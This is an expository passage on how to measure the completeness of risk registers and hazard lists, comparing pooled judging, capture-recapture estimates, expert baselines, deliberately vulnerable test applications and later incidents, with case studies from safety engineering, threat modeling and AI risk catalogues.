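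A judge can't wait to see whether a risk comes true, and a fire that never breaks out was still a risk. Leidner therefore bases the test on text. At the most basic level, an entry is correct if the passage it came from supports including it. He takes this to mean that more analysts, working independently, would include the risk on that evidence than would leave it out. The judge then reads a text and decides what it supports, much like a TREC assessor.

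This limits the gold standard to risks that someone has written about. If an engineer knows from experience that a machine is likely to fail, but no document says so, the register entry has no passage to support it. According to the patent application, companies with little news coverage may have "vastly incomplete" risk profiles. Several news-based systems might find the same three risks for a small supplier because the archive contains only those three, and their pool would look complete even if the supplier faced other risks.

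News coverage can also come too late to keep a register current. Pei and colleagues applied their best model to 277,112 Bloomberg articles from 2018 to 2022. For Boeing, product risks were already prominent in 2018, when the first 737 MAX crashed. Legal risks became prominent in 2019, after a second crash led regulators to intervene. Risks from the wider economy and society rose sharply in February 2020, when the new coronavirus was already a global health emergency, but other kinds of risk did not rise until April.

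Companies' own disclosures have a similar weakness. Gauch (2024) studied 29,070 company-years of US risk disclosures from 2005 to 2022 and found that companies made only limited updates, except after unforeseen events such as the financial crisis or the pandemic. A register can therefore have good textual support for every entry and still fail Leidner's test of currency.

A looser rule would admit the engineer's risk. *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) requires each documented risk to have either a credible citation or a clear scenario showing how it causes harm. It doesn't require peer-reviewed evidence, so that people can include risks nobody has documented before. But judges then have to decide whether a scenario is realistic, which leaves more room for disagreement than checking a passage.

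Experts can disagree a good deal even with a passage in front of them. Ekmekci and colleagues collected 4,514 judgments from eight experts, who were asked to choose between two extracts and answered "Neither" 72% of the time. Where two experts judged the same pair of extracts, average kappa (agreement beyond chance) was 0.284 with the original list of risk keywords and 0.144 with an expanded one. The experts were stating preferences rather than judging whether a risk was valid, so these figures are only indirect evidence of how much judges of a pool would agree.

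One difficulty was that a company can appear next to a risk word without bearing the risk. For example, one extract named Walmart, Target and Kroger as possible plaintiffs in lawsuits against other companies. Other entries contain too little information to judge. Slattery and colleagues discarded 87 entries that did not fit their definition of a risk, such as "Governance - Regulation" in a framework with no description of how regulation was a risk.

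### Three registers for one company

Documents in a TREC pool have identifiers, but risks have only names, which people use inconsistently. Slattery and colleagues point out that "privacy" can refer to a model leaking its training data or to freedom from government surveillance. Leidner and Schilder noticed that writers divide the subject differently, so cash flow may be a financial risk or an operational one. Leidner's own paper lists "litigation risk" for Acme in one register and "copyright litigation risk" in another.

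Suppose three groups produce registers for Acme. Group A mines news articles, group B holds a workshop with the staff, and group C reviews the company's contracts:

| Entry | A | B | C | Judges' decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office fire | Yes | Yes | | Accepted |
| Cash flow | Yes | Yes | Yes | Accepted |
| Falling demand | Yes | | | Accepted |
| Litigation | Yes | | Yes | Accepted |
| Copyright litigation | | Yes | Yes | Accepted |
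| Loss of the chief editor | | Yes | | Accepted |
| Bankruptcy of the only printer | | | Yes | Accepted |
| Regulatory fine | Yes | | | Rejected |

The registers have 13 entries in all, and removing exact repeats leaves eight. The judges reject the fine because A's program took it from an article in which a manager said he felt fine. A's precision is 4/5, or 80%, and that of B and C is 100%. Recall depends on how the organizer treats the two litigation entries:

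| Treatment of the litigation entries | Accepted risks | A's recall | B's recall | C's recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept apart | 7 | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| Merged | 6 | 67% | 67% | 50% |
| Kept apart, but copyright litigation also earns credit for litigation | 7 | 57% | 71% | 57% |

The ranking of the three groups depends on which rule is applied to their registers. If the entries are kept separate, the groups tie, with four of the seven risks each. If the entries are merged, C comes last, because two of its entries become one. Under the third rule, B comes first, because anyone who lists copyright litigation has also identified a kind of litigation.

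Merging also affects estimates of how many risks are missing. If the litigation entries stay separate, A and B each have four accepted risks and share two, so the capture-recapture formula gives an estimated total of 4 × 4 / 2 = 8. Together they have listed six, which leaves an estimated two missing. If the organizer merges the entries, A and B share three risks and the estimated total falls to 4 × 4 / 3, or about 5.3. Together they have then listed five, which leaves an estimated 0.3 missing.

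One sensible rule would be to keep two entries separate if they call for different actions. Leidner's management plan for Acme deals with copyright litigation by running manuscripts through a plagiarism checker, which would not help against a lawsuit for unfair dismissal. The organizer should choose a rule before seeing the registers, since a later choice could favor one of the groups.

### Rare and severe risks

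Plain recall gives every risk the same weight. That is reasonable for many searches, but a company can survive the loss of an editor more easily than the loss of its only printer. Suppose Acme merges the litigation entries and estimates the damage from each risk at $2 million for a fire, $4 million for cash flow, $3 million for falling demand, $2 million for litigation, $1 million for the editor's departure and $28 million for the printer's bankruptcy. The total is $40 million. An impact-weighted recall divides the damage from the risks a group found by this total:

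| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain recall | 67% | 67% | 50% |
| Impact-weighted recall | 28% | 23% | 85% |

C goes from last place to a clear lead. Without group C, the pool would have held only five accepted risks. A and B would each have had four of them, a pooled recall of 80%, and nobody would have known that the pool was missing the risks that account for 70% of the potential damage.

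Multiplying each loss by its probability can reverse the result again. If the printer has a 1% chance of going bankrupt in the coming year and every other risk has a 10% chance, C's share of the expected loss is 59%, compared with 61% for B and 74% for A. Expected loss is a sensible weight for a company that can absorb any single loss, but less sensible when one loss could close the company. Either way, the weights are estimates, and a risk that no group has listed gets no weight.

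Rare risks are also more likely to have only one source. Leidner and Schilder designed their method not to depend on how often a risk is mentioned, because important risks might be mentioned rarely. Leidner warns against treating frequency as a sign of probability, since people may discuss a risk often because they already understand it well. The same caution applies to a pool, where an organizer who saved effort by sending the judges only entries that two groups had submitted would drop the printer's bankruptcy. A majority vote among the judges could also remove it if only one of them knew the printing trade.

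The 2026 version of the AI Risk Repository, published by Slattery and colleagues, covers 74 frameworks. Only about two of them (3%) mention the welfare of AI systems, and about five (7%) mention risks from several AI systems interacting. A pool with half a dozen contributors could easily have missed both, though a risk with few sources is not necessarily severe, or even real.

Leidner adopts the writer Nassim Taleb's distinction between gray swans, which are unlikely and hard to anticipate, and black swans, which nobody could anticipate even in principle. Both can have a huge impact. He leaves black swans outside the scope of computer-supported methods and focuses on gray swans. Similarly, adding contributors to a pool may bring in more gray swans, but no contributor can list a risk that nobody could anticipate.

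### A list that keeps changing

TREC's judgments remain usable for years because the documents don't change, but a company's risks do, and Leidner recommends updating the register regularly. In an appendix, he suggests a form of probability theory in which the set of possible events grows as new evidence appears. For example, someone who has only seen a coin land on heads or tails could add the edge as a possible outcome after seeing it happen. The names of risks also change, and in *Towards Automating People and Company Risk Extraction for Extended Due Diligence Support*, Leidner and Nugent describe a way to keep learning new ones.

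According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), the database grew from about 770 risk categories in August 2024 to over 1,700 in December 2025, as the number of frameworks rose from 43 to 74. Many of the added categories may only reword older ones, so the increase is not a count of newly discovered risks. But the number of subdomains also rose, from 23 to 24, and a framework that covered 70% of the old subdomains would cover 67% of the new set if it did not mention the added one.

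Derczynski and colleagues expect their risk cards to evolve, merge or split, which would change the denominator of recall even if no new danger arose.

An organizer could avoid this problem by giving all the groups the same archive, ending on a set date, and having the judges decide which risks the archive supported as of that date. This would be close to an ordinary TREC task, and recall would have a definite meaning, the share of the documented risks that a system found. However, the staff workshop would no longer fit the test, because its members draw on knowledge that isn't in the archive. The test could compare text-mining systems, but it couldn't establish whether a company has identified most of its risks.

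### An expert's list as the standard

In threat modeling, security analysts list the possible attacks on a planned system. The most common alternative to a pool in this field is a list written by experts. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) compared 56 threat models from six tools based on language models with four human baselines representing both novices and experts. The threat models covered two applications that use biometric authentication. A program matched the tools' threats to the human ones by similarity of meaning. The tools performed poorly overall, especially on expert-level threats.

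An expert's list takes less work to produce than a pool and has a more consistent level of detail, which removes some of the trouble with entries like Acme's two kinds of litigation. But Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, object that experts may disagree, work at different levels of abstraction or miss relevant threats. If a tool finds a real threat that the expert missed, a comparison with the expert's list counts it as an error. In pooling, judges also review what the tool found, so they can recognize the threat as real. An organizer who has an expert's list can still add it to the pool as another register without losing anything.

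### Systems with known flaws

To avoid relying on an expert's list, Adamov and colleagues used applications that their developers had deliberately made insecure for training and testing. AzureGoat, a web application with its cloud infrastructure, has seven known vulnerabilities, and VulnBank, an imitation bank, has 63. The researchers gave only architecture diagrams, data flow diagrams and descriptions to two tools: the Microsoft Threat Modeling Tool, which uses a fixed scheme of six threat types, and their own tool, ThreMoLIA, which used the language model GPT-5 in this test. An expert then checked which known vulnerabilities were described by the threats the tools listed.

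| Application | Microsoft tool | ThreMoLIA, best result |
|---|---|---|
| AzureGoat | 4 of 7 (57%) | 7 of 7 (100%) |
| VulnBank | 35 of 63 (56%) | 58 of 63 (92%) |

The Microsoft tool missed all ten vulnerabilities in VulnBank's AI customer support. ThreMoLIA's total of 58 comes from merging the results of two configurations, which found 54 and 52 on their own. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the Microsoft tool ran only once.

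These figures also allow a rare check on capture-recapture, because the true total is known. If the merged result is simply the union, the two configurations shared 54 + 52 − 58 = 48 vulnerabilities. The formula then gives a total of 54 × 52 / 48 = 58.5, which suggests that at most one is missing, but five were. Both configurations used the same model and diagrams, so they probably tended to miss the same vulnerabilities.

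The known vulnerabilities can be used to check whether a tool finds them, but not whether the other threats it lists are valid. Adamov and colleagues measured recall and did not penalize additional threats, reasoning that the number of valid ones has no upper limit, so a tool that listed every conceivable attack would score 100%. An analyst still had to decide whether a threat and a vulnerability were the same, since the two can be described quite differently. Both applications are also public, so the model might have seen them in training. The researchers renamed them to reduce this danger.

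Liu and Böhme (2026), in *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, had the same difficulty with precision. Their program, CREED, correctly explained 39 of 50 known vulnerabilities in real software, a recall of 78%. They could not calculate precision automatically, because many of its other reports also seemed reasonable. Instead they measured overhead, the number of reports per known vulnerability found, which was 7.9. That comes to about 308 reports, of which some 270 matched none of the known vulnerabilities. Overhead treats all of these as false alarms, so it is a worst-case measure. The unmatched reports have the same status as unjudged documents at TREC.

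Liu and Böhme could also run CREED on a repaired version of each program. If CREED still reports the same problem, the flaw probably didn't trigger the original report. Risk registers can't be checked this way, because nobody can create a copy of Acme that differs only in having a printer that can't go bankrupt.

### Incidents that occur later

Leidner wants risk models to be compared with real outcomes. An evaluator could store several registers today, wait five years and check which incidents from that period each register had listed. This would directly test whether a register is current, without relying on anyone's opinion of what might happen. Two frameworks in the December 2025 update of the AI Risk Repository are already based on incidents, one on 499 reported failures of generative AI and the other on 135 incidents with chatbots.

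The main drawback is that severe risks are often rare. A risk with a 1% chance of occurring each year has about a 5% chance of occurring within five years, so a register scored against one company's history will usually get no credit for listing it. Across 100 similar companies, an evaluator could expect about five cases in that time if the risk occurs independently at each company. But a shock such as a pandemic affects many companies at once, leaving the evaluator with something closer to a single observation.

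Prevention also distorts the score. If Acme's register leads it to hire a second printer, the first printer's bankruptcy may never disrupt the business, and the entry gets no credit. An entry without a matching incident isn't necessarily wrong, so later incidents can't be used to measure the register's precision. Vague entries also have an unfair advantage. "Demand risk" would match a recession, a new competitor or a boycott, but it would have done little to help the company prepare for any of them.

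Later incidents may be more useful for checking a pool than for replacing it. Suppose an organizer pools registers for several companies and stores the accepted risks with a date. If 20 serious incidents follow and the pools had listed 14, coverage was 70% for the kinds of risk that led to incidents in that period. The other six would be evidence of blind spots shared by all the contributors, which cannot be detected from the overlap between their registers.

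## Joined hazard lists in practice

Decades before Leidner proposed pooling risk registers, safety engineers were comparing independently written hazard lists to find out how many hazards a single analysis misses. Their studies show how much such lists overlap, but most do not include the judging that turns a joined list into a gold standard.

### Two contractors' hazard logs

Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006) describe one such comparison in *Measuring Hazard Identification*. The UK Ministry of Defence had chosen two companies to develop competing designs for the same piece of land-based equipment. Both worked from the same user requirements and followed the same safety standard, and each kept its own hazard log. An independent safety auditor compared the two logs halfway through this phase. A different auditor compared them again at the end, without seeing the first auditor's results.

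The auditors had to decide which entries described the same hazard. Their decisions fell into four classes:

| Class | Contractor 1's entry | Contractor 2's entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Equivalent wording and meaning | Inadvertent operation of a certain device | The same device inadvertently activated |
| 2. Different wording, clearly the same intent | Exposure to excessive noise | High audible noise level |
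| 3. One entry corresponds to several | Stressful working environment; inadequate training; inadequate electronic manuals | Human error |
| 4. No match | Exposure to excessive vibration | |
| 4. No match | | Inadequate ventilation |

The noise entries took some judgment, because contractor 1's wording refers to the people operating the equipment, whereas contractor 2's could also mean that the noise reveals their position to an enemy. Class 3 was the most difficult. The researchers were most interested in the class 4 entries, because each might be a hazard of both designs that one contractor had overlooked.

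These are the results, with the percentages recalculated from the counts. The midpoint figures leave out some optional enhancements that the project later abandoned. The estimated total comes from the capture-recapture formula.

| | Midpoint | End |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor 1's hazards | 45 | 40 |
| Contractor 2's hazards | 33 | 41 |
| In both logs | 22 | 35 |
| Joined list | 56 | 46 |
| Estimated total | 67.5 | 46.9 |
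| Contractor 1's share of the joined list | 80.4% | 87.0% |
| Contractor 2's share of the joined list | 58.9% | 89.1% |
| Contractor 1's share of the estimated total | 66.7% | 85.4% |
| Contractor 2's share of the estimated total | 48.9% | 87.5% |

The enhancements added one hazard to contractor 1's midpoint log and seven to contractor 2's, bringing the logs to 46 and 40 hazards. None of the eight matched a hazard in the other log, so the number in common stayed at 22. The joined list then had 64 hazards, and the estimated total was 83.6. Contractor 1's log contained 71.9% of the joined list, although the paper prints 60.6%.

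Unlike the gold standard from a TREC pool, the joined list includes every entry in either log, even any that a judge would have rejected. The comparison still helped the ministry tell the winning contractor about some hazards it might have missed, which didn't require knowing the total number of hazards.

### Why the two logs converged

The capture-recapture estimate of hazards that both contractors had missed fell from 11 or 12 at the midpoint to about one by the end. Caseley and colleagues thought the analyses had possibly matured, and contractor 2's log did gain eight entries. But contractor 1's log lost five, and the joined list shrank by ten. The estimated total fell by about 20, which is hard to explain by better searching alone, since that should add hazards. The contractors may have merged or reworded entries, or dropped hazards that no longer applied as their designs developed.

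The change of auditor is another possible explanation. If the first auditor had accepted 30 matches instead of 22, the midpoint estimate would have been 45 × 33 / 30 = 49.5, close to the final figure. If the second auditor had accepted 30 instead of 35, the final estimate would have been 54.7. A few borderline decisions can therefore produce much of the apparent improvement. The second auditor did not see the first results, which made the two comparisons independent but left no way to tell a stricter auditor from a real difference between the logs. Having both auditors match both pairs of logs would have separated these explanations with little extra work, since the easier matches took an experienced engineer very little time.

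Shared methods may also have increased the overlap. Both contractors used HAZOP (hazard and operability study), in which a team works through a design and asks how each part could deviate from its intended behavior. Both also used checklists and their experience of similar projects. Their safety engineers were of a similar standard, and they spent almost the same time on three related tasks (344 and 350 hours). Caseley and colleagues count these similarities as reasons for confidence in the results. The similarities do make the comparison between the contractors fairer, but they weaken an estimate of what both missed, because two teams with the same checklist will tend to overlook whatever it omits.

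The contractors agreed less on how serious the hazards were. They gave 23 of the 35 shared hazards (66%) the same severity, and differed by one level on seven and by two levels on three. In the other two cases, one contractor called the possible accident negligible and the other called it catastrophic. Some differences were justified, for example where a design used more toxic materials. Still, anyone who weights recall by impact needs a common severity scale as well as a common list.

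### Suokas's three measures

Caseley and colleagues compared their figures with measures that the Finnish researcher Jouko Suokas had developed two decades earlier. Suokas (1985), in *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, had parallel teams analyze the same workplaces or plants independently, then compared their results with those of other methods and with actual accidents. This gave three measures:

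reliability = hazards that one person or team found / all hazards found in the experiment

coverage = hazards that the method found / all hazards found in the experiment that the method is designed to find

validity = hazards in accident reports that the method found / all hazards in accident reports

Reliability is the same measure as pooled recall. Suokas's coverage differs from pool coverage because it describes one method and uses the findings of other methods as the standard.

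Suppose two teams apply HAZOP to a plant and list ten hazards between them, eight of which the first team found. That team's reliability is 80%. Other methods then reveal six more hazards, but only two are of a kind that HAZOP is designed to find. HAZOP's coverage is 10/12, or 83%, because the calculation leaves out the other four. If five hazards later appear in accident reports and three of them were on the HAZOP list, HAZOP's validity is 60%.

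In Suokas's experiments, as Caseley and colleagues report them, HAZOP's reliability for hazards reached 100% in only one of three studies. It fell to as little as 50% when the comparison also included events that could lead to an accident and permanent conditions that made one more likely. HAZOP looked more complete when compared with other analyses (89% coverage) than with accidents (71% validity), though even accident reports don't reveal every hazard of a system. In one case the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards, so choosing the most experienced contributors doesn't guarantee a better pool.

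Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, examined which kinds of causes the methods miss. They collected 51 incidents from seven Finnish process plants and 18 from a data bank, then judged which contributing causes HAZOP and three other methods would have identified. Overall validity was 55%. It was 66% for physical causes, 49% for human causes and 33% for causes involving management and information. Because nobody had analyzed the plants for this test, the figures depend on the researchers' judgment of what each method would have found. If the pattern is right, pooling several of these methods would still produce a list that is weak on management failures.

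### Two workshops at one clinic

The defense contractors used similar methods, but *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) compared two different ones. The study took place at a London service where pharmacists manage patients on the blood-thinning drug warfarin. In SWIFT (structured what-if technique), a group asks what would happen if a step in the work went wrong. In HFMEA (healthcare failure modes and effects analysis), the group lists how each step can fail and scores each failure for likelihood and severity.

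A different group of five staff members took part in each workshop, but both groups had the same mix of professions. The researchers held both workshops on the same day so that the groups couldn't talk to each other. The SWIFT group identified 61 risks in two hours, and the HFMEA group identified 72 in six hours.

Two researchers then matched the lists independently. Their first decisions agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.48, and both felt the need for a category between a match and no match. For example, "unaware of patient transport needs" covers only some of the special requirements in the other list. After discussion they settled on these figures:

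| | Fully matched in the other list | Partly matched | Not matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWIFT's 61 risks | 17 | 11 | 33 |
| HFMEA's 72 risks | 16 | 14 | 42 |

The two lists have different numbers of full matches because one entry sometimes corresponds to two in the other list. More than half of the entries in each list had no counterpart at all. The HFMEA group gave its highest risk rating to 12 of the hazards it wanted to analyze further. None of these had a full match in the SWIFT list, and seven, including the recording of an incorrect dose, had no match at all.

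Potts and colleagues used capture-recapture to estimate that 190 risks may exist, counting each partial match as half a match. The joined list had about 110, or 58% of that estimate. The same formula gives about 150 risks if partial matches count as full matches, and about 258 if they don't count at all.

Even the highest of these figures could be too low, because both groups worked from the same diagram of the clinic's tasks, which covered only work under the clinic's control. Earlier investigations had found serious problems in communication with other services, especially family doctors, but both lists largely omitted them. Neither group mentioned hygiene or the safe handling of needles, although the clinic takes blood samples. The HFMEA group discussed whether patients understood their treatment, but set the subject aside because it did not fit the procedure. Potts and colleagues concluded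 that the initial choice of scope considerably influences the results, and recommended combining several methods with records of past incidents.

The SWIFT and HFMEA workshops had different participants, so some of the disagreement may come from the people rather than the methods. The study can't separate the two effects because it included only one workshop for each method.

### A failure that two hospital teams missed

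In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) tested a joined list against incidents. Two teams at different hospitals in the same English NHS trust had examined the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin with failure mode and effects analysis, the method from which HFMEA derives. Potts and colleagues note that the teams identified few of the same risks, which might suggest that their joined list covered a wide range.

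The researchers found 22 relevant incidents in three years of the trust's reports. The joined list included the type of failure in 13 of them, which gave it a validity of 59%. Of the other nine incidents, seven were omitted doses, which neither team had listed, and two were prescriptions for the wrong route.

The most frequently reported failure, a patient not receiving a prescribed drug, was missing from both lists, although it is hardly obscure. Adding that one entry would have raised validity to 20/22, or 91%. A single entry can change the measure this much when there are few incidents and most of the misses are of one type. Shebl and colleagues also asked 56 other health professionals to review the results. Only three replied, but one named further omissions, such as failing to check for allergies.

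### Pooling incident records at Oak Ridge

None of these studies used TREC's procedure, but one recent safety project did, for a narrower task than finding hazards. *HARNESS* (Das, Wiggins and colleagues, 2025) describes that project's system, also called HARNESS, which Oak Ridge National Laboratory built to warn of hazards in planned work at US Department of Energy sites. The system searches 65,107 past incident and safety records for those relevant to a work plan, then uses language models to write a report on possible hazards and ways to control them.

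To evaluate the search, Das and colleagues pooled the top ten records from each of six variants of their system for each of five work plans, citing TREC. People judged up to 25 different records per plan on a scale from 0 to 2. The researchers then scored each variant on its first five records, and the best had a precision of 0.92 and a recall of 0.243.

That recall looks poor, but five results can't contain many more relevant records than this. A precision of 0.92 means that an average of 0.92 × 5 = 4.6 of the five records were relevant. If these 4.6 make up 24.3% of the known relevant records, then:

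known relevant records per plan = 4.6 / 0.243 = 18.9

highest possible recall with five results = 5 / 18.9 = 0.26

Dividing one average by another gives an exact result only if every plan has the same number of relevant records. But the scores of the other five variants give estimates between 18.8 and 19.6, so 19 is a good approximation. The best variant achieved about 92% of its highest possible recall.

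If people judged at most 25 records per plan and 19 were relevant, at least three quarters of the judged records were relevant, whereas NIST becomes suspicious of a pool at one third. The pool probably missed many relevant records ranked below the top ten, in which case true recall is well below 0.243. If the archive held 100 relevant records, for instance, recall would be less than 5%.

The six variants were also far from independent, because one team designed them all and they searched the same archive using overlapping combinations of keywords, document titles and similarity of meaning. The test was too small to reliably rank variants with similar results. Across the five plans, the best variant placed 23 relevant records in its top-five lists, and the second best, which searched by title only, placed 22.

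More important for risk identification, the pool consisted of records of past events, not predicted hazards. A work plan can involve a hazard that no record mentions, and a relevant record doesn't guarantee that the final report will name the right hazard. Das and colleagues evaluated the reports separately by having GPT-4 compare 20 of them with their work plans and rate them from 1 to 5. The reports scored 5.0 for accuracy but only 3.0 for completeness. GPT-4 had no independent list of hazards to check them against, so the completeness score does not measure recall. A pooled test of the reports would have required several groups to predict hazards for the same plans and experts to judge the combined predictions.

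### Joined lists of AI risks

The largest joined lists of risks now concern artificial intelligence. One of them is the AI Risk Repository of Slattery and colleagues. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) points out that the repository keeps its sources' vocabulary, so equivalent concepts from different frameworks appear as separate entries. This preserves the evidence of which source named which risk, but anyone using the repository as a gold standard would first have to merge the equivalent entries.

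Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) merged duplicates for *The AI Model Risk Catalog*. They began with 461,181 model cards, the pages on which developers describe their models on the sharing platform Hugging Face. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and 96% of those sections were exact copies of others. Removing the copies left 2,672 cards, from which GPT-4o extracted risks. Software that compared wording and meaning reduced these to 3,588 entries. One researcher then read the entries and removed further duplicates, and another checked the deletions, which left 2,863. The software had therefore missed at least 725 duplicates, about a fifth of the entries it kept.

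As with TREC runs, the number of contributors is a poor guide to their independence. Nearly half a million model cards contained fewer than 3,000 distinct discussions of risk, because developers reuse templates and copy text from the cards of the models they build on.

Rao and colleagues also compared how much attention developers, the research frameworks in the AI Risk Repository, and reported incidents gave to different types of risk. These are some of the shares:

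| Type of risk | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

They conclude that both groups neglect misinformation and malicious use, especially fraud and manipulation. The figures support this as a claim about emphasis, more strongly for developers than for researchers. The figures do not measure recall, because a framework that describes AI-assisted fraud once has identified the risk, however few of its entries mention it. The shares in each column also add up to 100%, so writing more about bias lowers the share for fraud. Incident reports have gaps too, since slow changes such as growing inequality seldom appear in the news as incidents.

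*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) compares the hazards that language models from five companies identified in a car's emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's landing controller. The models used STPA (systems-theoretic process analysis), a method for finding commands that become dangerous if, for example, a controller gives them too late or not at all. GPT-4o listed an average of 45 such unsafe control actions per system, and Claude Sonnet 4 listed 183. The tool requires a model to consider four kinds of failure for every command, so a model that divides the system into more commands gets a longer list. Claude therefore didn't necessarily find four times as many dangers.

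Matching the models' lists was as hard as matching the contractors' logs. The tool originally compared identifiers and reported total disagreement when models used different names for the same controller. Tetteh and colleagues replaced this with a comparison of words, which ignores common words such as "to", divides the number of words two entries share by the number of distinct words across the two, and accepts a match above 0.4. The two noise hazards in the defense logs share only the word "noise" out of six distinct words, so they score 1/6, or 0.17, and this method would reject a match that the auditor considered clear. When a separate language model compared entries by meaning, match rates were 43 to 61 percentage points higher for everything except controllers. Tetteh and colleagues treat these higher rates as an upper bound. An auditor's decisions on the same pairs would show which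 method is more accurate.

The researchers did join the results of two models in another experiment, in which the tool analyzed its own design. A program searched the output for keywords associated with 21 principles of sound hazard analysis that the researchers had written beforehand. Claude Opus 4.8 covered 17 of the principles, Claude Sonnet 4 covered 16, and together they covered 18, so 15 were covered by both. Capture-recapture therefore estimates a total of 17 × 16 / 15 = 18.1, which suggests that the models missed nothing, when in fact they missed three. Principles are not hazards, and keywords are a crude test, but one would expect an underestimate from two models made by the same company.

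None of these projects had people judge a joined list of AI risks the way TREC's assessors judge a pool. Rao and colleagues checked for duplicates and for errors in extraction and classification, and Slattery and colleagues discarded entries that did not fit their definition of a risk. Neither step shows whether a given risk applies to a particular system.

In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber (2023) judged the output of a single model in this way. They asked an early version of ChatGPT 78 questions about three designs of a water heater and reviewed every answer themselves. They found something correct and useful in 64% of the answers and something incorrect in 59%. These percentages are out of date because current models are far more capable, but the procedure would work equally well for the combined answers of several models.

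*Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) gives a reason to include human analysts in such a pool. It argues that a model can recall well-documented risks that a team overlooks, while the team may know of new hazards specific to its own system.

Judging a large joined list by hand would take a lot of work, and *LITMUS* (2026), by Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues at IBM, describes a way to automate part of it. Given a risk and a planned use of AI, their program searches the web for evidence that the risk applies. The researchers tested it on 200 pairs of risks and uses based on real incidents, and on 120 pairs that ChatGPT had written so that the risk would not apply. The program judged that the risk applied in 196 of the real pairs and 33 of the ChatGPT pairs. When the researchers had it check the opposite claim, that the risk did not apply, those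 counts fell to 177 and 11.

Tirupathi and colleagues do not treat the program's verdicts as ground truth. They argue that two equally well-informed experts can legitimately disagree about whether a risk applies, because the decision also depends on which harms they consider important. When three experts reviewed 50 of the program's records for logic, relevance and the direction of the evidence, each pair agreed 72% of the time on average.

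One of the program's errors shows the danger of judging risks by published evidence. The program had to assess the risk that a system for forecasting house prices would not be capable enough for its task. It found studies of highly accurate forecasting models and concluded that the evidence contradicted the risk. The case was based on the property company Zillow, which had shut down its home-buying division because its price predictions were inaccurate.
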